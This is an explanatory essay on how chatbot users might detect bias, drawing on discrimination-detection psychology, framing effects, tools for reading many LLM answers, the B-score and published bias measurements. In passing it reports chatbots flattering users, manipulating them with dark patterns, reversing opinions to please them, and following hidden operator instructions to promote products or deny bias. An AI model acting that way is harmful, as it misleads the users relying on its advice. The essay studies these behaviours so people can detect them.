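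The labels came from comparing answers with and without the user's preference. A user can roughly repeat that comparison by asking again in a new chat without giving her opinion. One changed answer wouldn't prove much, because even on the topics that Jiang and colleagues kept, a model could give its less common answer up to 20% of the time when nobody expressed a preference.

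## Showing people many cases at once

Asking a chatbot the same question twice rarely settles whether it is biased, but a user might learn a lot from fifty answers on one page. Psychologists tested a version of this idea in the 1980s while studying why people overlook sex discrimination at work.

Faye Crosby and her colleagues compared two ways of presenting evidence of discrimination in 1986, and Cordova (1992) took up the same question in *Cognitive limitations and affirmative action*. Gilbert describes the design of several of these studies in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*. Students received sex, performance and salary data for an imaginary company with widespread discrimination in all ten of its departments. Half saw the data in one large table, and half saw it one department at a time. The students with the large table were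 much more likely to spot the discrimination, though Gilbert doesn't say how much more.

Opotow (1992) describes Cordova's result in *Affirmative Action and Social Justice*, her introduction to the journal issue that contained Cordova's paper. People in both formats had the same facts and recognised that women earned less, but only those who saw the aggregate data attributed the gap to sex discrimination.

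### How a pattern appears in a table

An invented company with four departments shows how this can happen. Each department employs one woman and one man in similar jobs, and only experience should affect their pay.

| Department | Woman's experience | Woman's salary | Man's experience | Man's salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 13 years | £31,000 | 9 years | £29,000 |
| Accounts | 7 years | £25,000 | 11 years | £31,000 |
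| Legal | 15 years | £33,000 | 11 years | £31,000 |
| Design | 5 years | £23,000 | 9 years | £29,000 |
| Average | 10 years | £28,000 | 10 years | £30,000 |

Someone who reads about one department at a time will find nothing wrong. The more experienced person always earns more, and in two of the four departments that person is the woman. The last row shows that the women have as much experience as the men but earn £2,000 less. A reader who sees all the rows can also tell that four extra years of experience are worth £2,000 to a woman and £6,000 to a man.

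A 1994 follow-up, *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, tested how much this matters. Participants again read about ten departments, and the researchers set the salaries so that either the women or the men earned less than their qualifications deserved. People easily detected the unfairness when the better-qualified sex had the lower salary within a department. They found it harder to detect when this didn't happen in any department, as in the table above. The first kind of unfairness is visible in a single case, while the bias in the vacuum cleaner recommendations resembles the second kind.

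People who saw the departments one by one still received all the data. A chatbot user normally sees only her own answers, so someone has to collect other users' answers before any display can help her. But a person who has used a chatbot for a year may have hundreds of answers in her own history, which she read in sequence while thinking about other things. She is much like the students who saw one department at a time, except that nobody asked her to judge whether the answers were fair.

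People may also see the pattern without applying it to themselves. Gilbert describes research that Crosby led in the 1980s on 182 men and 163 women with comparable jobs and training. The women earned significantly less on average, and most of them thought sex discrimination was a serious problem. Only 13 believed that it affected both women in general and themselves, and the rest felt "personally exempt". A user who reads a table of slanted answers could likewise accept that the chatbot is biased but assume that the answers she received were fine, and she might be right about any particular one.

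### Better detection or more suspicion

The large table might have helped people tell discrimination from fair treatment, or it might have made them more likely to suspect discrimination whether or not it had occurred. The experiments with ten discriminating departments can't separate these explanations, because both predict more reports of discrimination. The follow-up can't either, because one sex was always underpaid.

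Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, separate the two using signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people detect faint sounds and other physical signals. The theory measures the ability to tell signal from noise as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The customer from the opening section who suspects any uneven split in ten answers catches 80% of the biased chatbots and wrongly accuses 75% of the fair ones. Her d′ is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17, which is close to no ability at all. The 194-answer test also catches 80%, but with 5% false alarms, so its d′ is 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.48. A second measure, the criterion, captures how much evidence a person needs before she reports bias.

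Jakob and colleagues had people review decisions about pay rises. Participants first learned a rule for deciding who deserved a rise based on three performance scores. They then saw employees' names, portraits and scores alongside the supervisors' decisions, and flagged the decisions that might be biased. Some decisions followed the rule and others broke it, so the researchers could count both hits and false alarms. This task is easier than finding a bias in proportions, because an attentive participant could check each case on its own.

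Across five studies, people's expectations about who typically suffers discrimination affected how readily they suspected it. Whether someone was denied a pay rise or given one had a large effect on how readily people suspected discrimination, but only a small effect on how well they could tell biased decisions from fair ones. In a pilot study, men were better than women at telling them apart, which surprised the researchers.

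If the same holds for chatbots, people will be quick to suspect the biases they have heard of, whether or not the answers contain them. A user who reads fifty pieces of career advice will probably look for sexism. She is much less likely to notice that the advice keeps mentioning one firm's training courses, because that doesn't look like typical bias.

### When a table misleads

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same figures. In the first of ten experiments in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022), 448 Americans read about a school principal who hired half of the applicants for teaching jobs. Women made up 20% of the applicants and were as well qualified as the men. Some read that 20% of the people he hired were women, and others read that 20% of those he rejected were.

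Both descriptions fit the same decisions. If there were 100 applicants, the principal hired 10 women and 40 men and rejected the same numbers of each, so half of each sex got a job. Yet on average, people who saw the figure for those hired thought he discriminated against women (5.64), and people who saw the figure for those rejected thought he discriminated against men (4.53). The midpoint of the scale was 5, and higher numbers meant discrimination against women.

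According to Hsee and Li, people make this mistake because they overlook the group they don't see, even when they could easily work out its make-up, and compare the group they do see with an even split. When the researchers asked 154 other people for the ideal share of women among those hired or rejected, the answers averaged 49% for those hired and 47% for those rejected, although women were only a fifth of the applicants.

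The two habits lead to a simple model. Someone who sees the people hired judges the discrimination against women as 50% minus their share of that group. Someone who sees the people rejected judges it as women's share of that group minus 50%. When the employer hires half of the applicants, the difference between the two judgements is

100% − 2 × (women's share of all applicants)

which is 60 points for a 20% share and zero for an even split. The model correctly predicts which group will see more discrimination against the minority, but the size of the difference is less regular. In another experiment, an underrepresented minority made up 10% of the applicants, and the ratings differed by 0.80, less than the 1.11 for the school. The model predicts a larger difference, although the two cases also differed in other ways.

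The effect also appears when the employer is unfair. In a case about layoffs, southerners made up 30% of the staff, 10% of those who kept their jobs and 50% of those who lost them. People shown who stayed rated the discrimination against southerners at 8.07, while people shown who was laid off rated it at 6.57.

A page of chatbot recommendations leaves out the options the chatbot didn't choose. Suppose a fifth of a town's plumbers are women, and a neighbourhood group collects 50 chatbot recommendations of local plumbers, ten of them women. The chatbot has recommended women in proportion to their numbers, but many members will compare ten with 25, half the total, and conclude that it is sexist. To see their mistake, they would need a page that showed every available plumber, and a chatbot's answers don't include that list.

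Adding up the figures can mislead too. Imagine a careers chatbot that 100 men and 100 women ask whether they should apply for a course:

| Course | Men who asked | Men it encouraged | Women who asked | Women it encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Medicine | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Both | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

The chatbot encouraged men and women equally often on each course, but the bottom row suggests a large bias against women because a larger share of women than men asked about medicine, where it discouraged most people. In the salary table, by contrast, the averages revealed a bias that the separate departments hid. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone which comparison is right. If an earlier answer from the chatbot had steered the women away from engineering, for example, the totals would be the fairer measure.

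### Reading fifty answers on one page

In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), Gero, Swoopes and colleagues designed a page that displays tens or hundreds of LLM answers in full. They first interviewed eight people who work with LLMs, including doctors, start-up founders and two artists who study how chatbots treat queer identities. All eight read outputs themselves, because automatic scores had not helped them develop their applications. Many pasted the outputs into spreadsheets, and one founder printed a thousand and read them all.

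The simplest version of the page is a grid of answers. Other versions highlight phrases that recur word for word, or words that are unique to one answer. The researchers also invented a method called Positional Diction Clustering, which matches sentences that have similar wording and come at a similar point in different answers. The page can highlight these matches in the grid or stack them under one another, with the repeated text in grey. A reader with fifty versions of a children's story could compare all the opening sentences without reading any of the stories in full.

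In a controlled study, 24 people used the page and, for comparison, a plain list to rewrite an email and to find differences between models, with nine to 50 answers in front of them. Gero and colleagues report that the page made some tasks feasible that participants had considered too difficult. People were often reluctant to look at so many answers, but many got over this after trying the highlighting. In eight further case studies, people used the page for their own work, including looking for social bias.

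Participants in the two controlled tasks weren't asked to find a hidden bias, so the study can't show how often people would notice one or report one that wasn't there. It does show that people can work with dozens of answers, which the salary experiments assumed without testing.

A reader of such a page would notice within seconds if every story about a doctor used "he". A 60% preference for the quiet vacuum cleaner would be much harder to detect, because even a chatbot with no preference would split 50 answers at least as unevenly as 30 to 20 about a fifth of the time.

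Because the highlighting compares the answers with each other, it also can't mark anything that is missing from all of them. In the stacked view, a slanted phrase that appears in every answer counts as repetition and the page prints it in grey, so the most consistent bias could be the easiest for readers to skip.

Highlighting similar wording doesn't help much when a chatbot expresses the same slant in different words. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses an LLM to pick out fragments of each answer and label what each one does. In the paper's example, an explanation of immune cells for a child describes them "shooting their special microscopic guns", and another fragment compares them with armoured tanks. The tool groups the two as war imagery, although they share almost no words. The same method could in principle collect all the sentences that end on a politician's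 controversies rather than her successes.

Ten practitioners tried the tool and a simpler version that gave each answer only an overall score and a justification. With the fragments, they found 48% more cases where the LLM's ratings were inconsistent or disagreed with their own judgement. This counts the rating LLM's mistakes, so it doesn't measure how many biases people found in the answers. The mistakes also show why the practitioners couldn't simply trust the labels. An LLM that writes slanted answers may also fail to flag the slant when it sorts the fragments.

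### The B-score

A user who doesn't want to read fifty answers could have software count them. Vo and colleagues propose a measure, the B-score, that uses the difference they found between asking a question in separate chats and repeating it in one chat. For any answer a,

B-score(a) = (share of separate chats that give a) − (share of turns in one long chat that give a)

The method compares 30 answers from separate chats with 30 from a single chat in which the model can see its earlier answers. A model that can see its earlier answers is expected to correct an accidental preference, so a large positive score suggests that the answer was over-represented in the separate chats. Users can calculate the score without knowing the right answer or the fair proportions. The first two rows below are results for GPT-4o, and the last two are invented.

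| Answer | Separate chats | One long chat | B-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 7, from a request for a random digit | 70% | 10% | +0.60 |
| Biden, from a request to vote for Trump or Biden | About 100% | About 100% | 0 |
| The quiet vacuum cleaner | 60% | 50% | +0.10 |
| A machine that hidden instructions tell the chatbot to promote | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The measure works well for the digit. The eight models' favourite answers had an average B-score of +0.41 on requests for a random choice and +0.27 on questions that asked for an opinion.

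Vo and colleagues also used the score to help decide whether to accept or reject a model's answer. This raised the accuracy of those decisions by 9.3 points on their own 36 questions and by 2.9 points on established tests. The gains were modest, and accepting correct answers is a different task from finding a slant among answers that are all acceptable. Because the study tested models, it also doesn't show what people would do with the score.

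The B-score's main weakness is that it misses the most persistent biases, including any that a company has deliberately written into the instructions. Vo and colleagues interpret the zero for Biden as a sign of a genuine preference rather than a skew that appears only in separate chats. That distinction may matter to researchers, but it doesn't help a voter who thinks a chatbot should treat the two candidates alike. By her standard, a model that picks Biden every time is as biased as it could be, yet it gets the same score as a perfectly even-handed one. The promoted vacuum cleaner scores zero for the same reason.

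It would also miss a bias that depends on the user's name, since both sets of answers go to the same person. It needs answers that software can count, such as a digit or a brand, so it can't detect a slightly warmer tone.

A high B-score can also be a false alarm. Someone who asks for the best vacuum cleaner 30 times in one chat seems to be rejecting each suggestion, so a helpful chatbot might start naming others. The best machine would then get a high B-score because it was the best. Thirty answers are also too few to detect small biases reliably. Even if the answers in the long chat always split evenly between two machines, a fair chatbot would give one of them a score of +0.10 or more about 36% of the time.

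### Two replies side by side

Most people would rather compare two answers than fifty. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing two replies side by side exposes dark patterns, a web design term for tricks that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. They showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one reply that had a manipulative feature and one that didn't.

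Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, prying into private matters and apparent commercial agendas. They also noticed overconfidence and unfounded agreement. But they often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or considered them normal for a chatbot, especially when they were concentrating on the task, or relied on the AI and doubted their own judgement.

This is a small interview study, and its summary gives no detection rates, but it is relevant to the experiments with sycophantic chatbots. People in those experiments saw only one version, so they might have recognised the flattery if they had seen a plainer reply beside it. Shi and colleagues' participants did see a plainer reply, and some still thought the flattery was ordinary good manners. Readers can see from a comparison that two replies differ, but they still have to decide which one is unusual.

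Some participants recognised a manipulative feature but still preferred the reply because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Similarly, when the British writers could see both their own paragraph and the AI's version, they mostly chose the AI's.

All these features were present in a single reply, so the study didn't test for a bias that appears only in the proportions across many replies. If one chatbot recommends the quiet vacuum cleaner and another recommends its rival, the customer learns only that there are two reasonable choices. That may still help her resist any bias, because she now knows about a machine the first chatbot didn't mention. But she may buy the rival without finding out whether either chatbot was biased.

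### Pooling the answers of many users

If 194 customers each contribute one recommendation, no single customer needs to collect them all. The answers would come from separate chats, which makes them close to independent. They would also reflect the different ways customers phrase the question, which matters because the option a chatbot tends to recommend can change with the wording. A group of people with different names and opinions could find differences in how the chatbot treats them that none of them could see alone.

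The difficulty is getting people to report ordinary answers. Suppose a fair chatbot recommends two machines equally often, but customers who get the quiet one are twice as likely to post the answer, perhaps because they have read that the chatbot favours it. Two thirds of the posts will then show the quiet machine, a stronger apparent bias than the real one in the vacuum cleaner example. More posts will only make the group more certain of this false result. To avoid this, the members would have to agree on the question beforehand and report whatever answer they got.

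They would also need to combine the answers. One start-up founder whom Gero and colleagues interviewed put a few people in a conference room and had them read through a large set of outputs. He mainly wanted to catch the occasional terrible answer that would lose users' trust, and having several readers helps with that because only one of them has to see it. But if ten people look for a slight bias by reading twenty answers each and then discussing their impressions, none of them has seen the whole pattern, just as when people judge departments one at a time. A shared count of which product each answer recommended would help more than the discussion.

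A group's expectations can shape what it counts. A group that suspects political bias will probably count political words and ignore brand names. A group whose members have different suspicions would examine more features of the answers, but it would also run more tests, and some results would look alarming by chance. To guard against this, the group could use the first set of answers to generate ideas, then test the best one on a fresh set.

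### The price of looking

A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 40 minutes to read 50 answers of 200 words each, and more than two and a half hours to read 194. Highlighting and counting greatly reduce this time when the user knows what to count. They help less when the slant is in the emphasis or tone, because the user may have to read most of the text to understand what the differences mean.

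Even a 40-minute comparison is hard to justify for one purchase. It could be worthwhile for someone whose decisions affect many people, such as a teacher choosing a chatbot for a school or an employer who wants to use one to write references. One careful comparison also serves everybody who will use the same model, at least until the company updates it.

The choice of questions limits what anyone can find. In OpenAI's study of names, a large difference between the projects the chatbot suggested to Ashley and to Anthony disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some" in the request. Someone shown fifty pairs of answers to the second wording would have missed the difference. Whoever chooses the questions can also mislead people on purpose. A company, for example, could show hundreds of answers only on topics where its chatbot is even-handed. To judge what such a display shows, readers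 need to know who chose the questions and whether they resemble their own.

Showing answers from more chatbots helps only if the chatbots' biases differ. Americans who rated 24 models thought nearly all of them leaned left on 18 of 30 political questions. Someone who put one of those questions to four chatbots might see four similar answers and conclude from their agreement that the answer was neutral. Shared omissions are also hard to detect. If every chatbot leaves out a town where sales fell after the main street closed to cars, a hundred answers about car-free streets will look complete, and readers will discover the missing town only from a list that didn't come from a chatbot.

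## Knowing a chatbot's habits before using it

One person can compare hundreds of answers and pass on the result in a sentence, such as "this chatbot favours the quiet vacuum cleaner". Newspaper readers often rely on this kind of knowledge. Someone who knows that a newspaper supports the Conservatives can allow for a slant in its article about tax without having to find it, even if the article looks balanced. Chatbot users could do the same if they knew which way a model leaned and how to adjust for it.

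### General, specific and usable knowledge

The general knowledge that LLMs can be biased applies to every chatbot, so it gives a customer no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. Specific knowledge includes the subject and direction of the bias, for example that a particular model favours the quieter machine when someone asks about vacuum cleaners. The customer can use this knowledge if she also knows what to do about the bias, such as asking what the louder machine does better before she buys.

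Suppose that one of the two machines would suit her better, and that each is equally likely to be the one. A fair chatbot names the better machine 80% of the time, so she can be 80% confident in whatever it recommends. A biased chatbot names the quiet machine 90% of the time when it is the better one and 30% of the time when it isn't, which makes 60% overall. Her confidence that the recommended machine is the better one should then be

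- 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75% if the chatbot recommends the quiet machine
- 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) = 87.5% if it recommends the other one

She should follow the advice in both cases, but she has more reason to check it when it fits the chatbot's bias. In the same way, an endorsement of Labour is stronger evidence coming from a Conservative paper than from a Labour one. If she knew only that chatbots can be biased, she couldn't tell which recommendation to trust less. If she overcorrected and never bought the quiet machine, she would get the better one only half the time, compared with 80% if she followed the biased chatbot's advice.

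Specific knowledge helped in one experiment described earlier, where warnings that named a political direction reduced a chatbot's influence and a general warning didn't. But British writers who read that AI exaggerates opinions edited its paragraphs no more than other writers did. They knew the direction of the distortion, but not which words caused it or how much to tone them down.

### An assistant described by its values

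In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether people rely less on a writing assistant after seeing a description of its values. They asked 76 Americans and 73 Indians to write two short texts each. The first was about a favourite food or holiday, and the second was either a piece about a favourite celebrity or an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which participants could accept with the tab key.

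To describe the assistant, the researchers put 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, to GPT-4o at least ten times each and turned its answers into bar charts. According to the charts, family, friends and work were very important to the AI and politics was not important at all. One group saw no charts, and the other three saw them in different ways:

| What participants did before writing | Share of the text that came from the AI | Similarity between participants' texts |
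|---|---|---|
| Answered the 15 questions themselves | 36.4% | 0.531 |
| Saw the AI's values | 23.8% | 0.462 |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values | 29.7% | 0.581 |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values beside their own | 32.2% | 0.596 |

Gao and colleagues report that seeing the values reduced reliance by 20% on average. However, only the drop to 23.8% was statistically significant, and the four groups did not differ significantly overall (p = .127).

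Even the significant result is weaker than it looks. The test treated each participant's two texts as independent, although someone who accepts many suggestions in one text will probably do so in the other. The group with the large drop was also the only one that hadn't answered questions about its values just before writing. The charts may have led this group to write more themselves, but the questions may also have led the other groups to write less, perhaps because they were already tired of the task.

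### Less reliance or better judgement

Even if the charts reduced reliance on the assistant, they may not have improved people's judgement about which suggestions to use. Better judgement would mean rejecting suggestions that slanted the text and keeping the useful ones. The main measure was only how much of the text came from the AI, so a writer who ignored every suggestion would score 0% whether the suggestions were slanted or not.

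The charts also gave writers little help in choosing what to reject. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare all 21,557 suggestions with the 15 stated values, and most suggestions had nothing to do with most of the values. Suggestions most often supported the importance of leisure (34.7%), while only 0.05% supported the statement that politics doesn't matter. A typical suggestion was "i enjoyed them with my friends", which fits the AI's stated regard for friendship but wouldn't look biased. The researchers say they meant the charts to signal that an AI can have values, and they acknowledge that the charts might not match its suggestions.

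Some of the results suggest more than a general reluctance to accept suggestions. People who saw only the AI's values put personal details, such as a cornbread recipe that most women in a small town wanted, into 60.3% of their texts, compared with 38.8% in the group that saw no charts. Among everyone who saw the charts, those whose values differed more from the AI's used less of its text, which would be sensible if the suggestions reflected the AI's values.

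But this is a correlation, and national differences might explain it. Indian participants took 44.0% of their text from the AI and Americans 17.7%, and the analysis didn't adjust for country. People whose charts showed their own values beside the AI's also reduced their reliance the least. If writers had been correcting for particular differences, this group should have done best, because they could see the differences.

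General knowledge about AI had a similar correlation with reliance. Participants used about five percentage points less AI text for each additional point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, with a statement about being aware of AI's limitations. This doesn't show that the knowledge caused the difference, and neither does the finding that Democrats who said they knew a lot about AI were influenced less by a political chatbot.

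A good test would be to give some writers a false description of the assistant's values. If they also accepted fewer suggestions, the charts would be working by making people suspicious. If only a true description helped, and people used it to reject the suggestions it applied to, they would be using specific knowledge.

### Learning by exposure

Newspaper readers often learn a paper's politics by reading it for years, and there is good evidence that people can learn a chatbot's style the same way. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people judge whether articles were written by a human or an AI. The articles came in batches, each with 30 from publications such as National Geographic and 30 written by AI with the same titles and about the same length.

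Four readers who didn't use LLMs for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles in the first batch, but also 52% of the human ones. Five readers who frequently wrote with LLMs flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. On the d′ scale from the previous section, the first group scored roughly 0.1 and the second roughly 3.2. The frequent users had no special training, and nobody told them which answers were right. Over five batches, their majority vote misclassified only one of 300 articles.

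The researchers found one excellent judge and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, so these five may not represent frequent users. Their work includes editing and copywriting, and they may have been unusually attentive to wording before they used ChatGPT.

They looked for signs visible in a single article: words that AI overuses (such as "testament" and "crucial"), formulaic structure, and vaguely optimistic endings. The other four mistook any fancy word or neutral tone for a sign of AI, yet were nearly as confident in their judgements (4.03 out of 5, against 4.39).

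This skill probably doesn't carry over fully to slant, because it depends on having examples whose origin is known. People who ask ChatGPT for a draft know the result is AI writing, and they have read human writing all their lives, so they get plenty of practice comparing the two. But nobody tells them which of its answers were slanted, and they have no collection of unslanted answers to compare them with. Slant can also be harder to detect because a vacuum cleaner recommendation contains only one choice that matters, while an article contains hundreds of word choices.

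Exposure might still help with a slant that shows in the wording, such as a stock phrase that a model uses about one party. It is less likely to help with omissions. Russell and colleagues didn't test either.

Knowledge of a chatbot's style can also go out of date. One of the five frequent users caught 86.7% of GPT-4o's articles but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the o1-pro articles disguised as human writing. Another, who had never used Claude, caught 80% of its articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in that batch. The other three did well with every model.

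### Predicting a model from a few answers

Most users see only a small part of what a chatbot does and have to guess the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had got another question right, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tests.

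For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. When it did, their new estimate could be badly wrong. For example, people who saw Llama 2 correctly answer a question about Hume's theory of morality became more confident that it could say which of two characters had done something clearly wrong, one who stabbed somebody or one who took away his son's games as a punishment. Llama 2 answered that second question incorrectly.

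The study used old models and was about correct answers rather than slant, but people may generalise about slant in the same way. A user who gets an even-handed answer about tax might assume that the chatbot is also even-handed about policing. But slant can vary by issue. Mistral Large, for example, was strongly conservative on policing despite being liberal on several other issues.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested predictions of a model's preferences directly. They had 300 Americans make nine economic decisions, then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. Participants read the exact instructions that the chatbot had received, and earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice. These are four of the decisions:

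| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of getting back three times the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other | 57% | 51% | 10% |

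In all nine decisions, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what they chose themselves than to what GPT-4o chose. On the first bet, people expected the AI to be bolder than they were, but it was far more cautious. Individuals also projected their own preferences onto it. For every ten extra tokens a person gave away, they predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more.

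Participants who had used generative AI more were no better at predicting its choices. This contrasts with the result for writing style, probably because frequent users read AI prose every day but rarely learn how a model would split money with a stranger. Even if they saw one such decision, it wouldn't show them how it differed from the average person's.

The table also shows why a user who had heard that GPT-4o was "generous" or "cautious" would often have predicted the wrong thing. It gave more money away than people did but was much less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. It was more cautious than people on the first bet, where the average return is only 5% of the stake (0.35 × 3 = 1.05), and bolder on the second, where it is 25% (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25), so it may have been responding more strongly to the odds.

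He and colleagues also show mathematically that people who underestimate an AI's bias can be worse off when the AI is less biased. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between her decision and the best one for her. Her usual rule of thumb gives an average loss of 1, and she perceives only a fifth of the AI's bias. If the AI is off by 6, she thinks it is off by 1.2, expects a loss of 1.44, and doesn't use it. If the developer reduces the bias to 4, she thinks it is off by 0.8 and expects a loss of only 0.64. She will then let the AI decide whenever the effort of working out the answer herself would outweigh a loss of 0.64, and each time she will actually lose 16.

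People also misjudge chatbots that they have designed. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked people to write the instructions for an emotional support chatbot, and found that they misjudged 11 of 15 traits, which included empathy and sycophancy. To measure a trait such as empathy, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it gave empathetic and cold responses, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for empathy. They then calculated how far a participant's instructions pushed the model in that direction. The study therefore compared people's judgments with the model's internal activity, which may not match how the chatbot would behave in a conversation.

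Some participants saw a diagram of these predicted traits, which raised their trust in the chatbot but didn't change how they revised their instructions.

Models can have stable habits even when users struggle to detect them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a statistical program to predict models' decisions in one subject area from their behavior in two others. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, even when both the subject and the style of instruction were new. Less capable models were much harder to predict. The program had far more data than an ordinary user and a consistent way of combining it, so users might do better relying on a summary of a model's habits than on their own impressions.

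### Asking the chatbot to confess

A chatbot's own account of its biases is poor evidence, although asking for one seems to be the easiest way to look for them. The model normally has no access to the answers it gave other customers, and no tally of them. If a customer writes, "You only recommended that one because you're biased towards quiet machines, didn't you?", it may apologise and agree. It generates this as it generates any other text, by predicting what should come next, and an apology is a likely reply to an accusation.

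Sycophancy makes this worse, since a model may reverse even a settled opinion to suit the user. A confession is informative only if biased chatbots confess more often than fair ones. Suppose that one chatbot in five has the bias the customer suspects, and that under pressure 80% of the biased ones confess, but so do 70% of the fair ones. After a confession, the probability of bias is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 22%

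which is hardly more than the 20% she started with.

A chatbot's denial that it is biased is not reliable evidence either. The operator's hidden instructions may forbid the chatbot to admit anything, as the instructions for unlabelled persuasion did in the bookshop experiment. The chatbot may also repeat true findings from published research, but that research will usually be about earlier models.

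The user's suspicion may still be right, because a chatbot can give a false explanation for a bias it really has. She would learn more by asking the original question again in new chats with one detail changed. She could also ask for the strongest case for the other machine and check those reasons against outside sources, which she can't do with a confession.

### Published measurements as a guide

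By 2026, developers and outside researchers had published measurements of several kinds of bias. The studies in earlier sections cover differences by name, political slant and approval of users' behaviour. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) compares models by company, generation and size, using questions from psychology and experimental economics put to each model 100 times. A hundred repetitions are enough to reveal a strong preference, but they would detect a 60% lean only about half the time.

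These studies don't cover some subjects users may ask about, such as vacuum cleaners. Even on the subjects they do cover, their questions may differ from a user's own. The Washington Post limited political answers to 30 words, and OpenAI's study of names used only the first message of each chat. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) shows that a biased message from the user can also increase a model's bias. It measured biases such as the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. When the user's message was biased, average bias rose in six of eight models, was unchanged in GPT-4o and fell in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The increases were small, between 0.022 and 0.051, compared with the models' starting scores of 0.34 to 0.44. A measurement made with neutral questions can therefore be roughly right but still understate the bias some users encounter.

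Developers can run tests on real conversations, which outsiders seldom see, but they choose what to publish about their own products. Outsiders have less reason to make a model look good, but their methods vary so much that different tests have rated Grok both the most left-wing major model and the most conservative. Users are safer relying on a reported bias if several independent tests have found it.

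She would have to read them first, and there are reasons to doubt that many people do. In the experiments described earlier, most people ignored sources right next to the answer, and very few opened a disclosure about advertising. Reading a technical report on another website takes far more effort. Most people would probably hear about the results from the news or from friends, who are likely to leave out the subject, the date and the version of the model and pass on only "ChatGPT is left-wing", which is close to general knowledge.

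The version matters because an update can quickly make a measurement obsolete. An old test of GPT-4o's sycophancy would have misled users during the April 2025 update, even though the model kept its name. Other habits may last through several versions, but users can't assume so without a new test.

An old measurement can still help a user decide what to test. If she suspects a chatbot of bias but doesn't know what kind, she might check 20 features of its answers. To keep her overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%, she has to test each feature at the 0.25% level. By the one-group formula, she then needs 371 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% lean. If she reads in a report that the previous version favoured quiet machines, she can test only for a lean in that direction, and 153 answers are enough.
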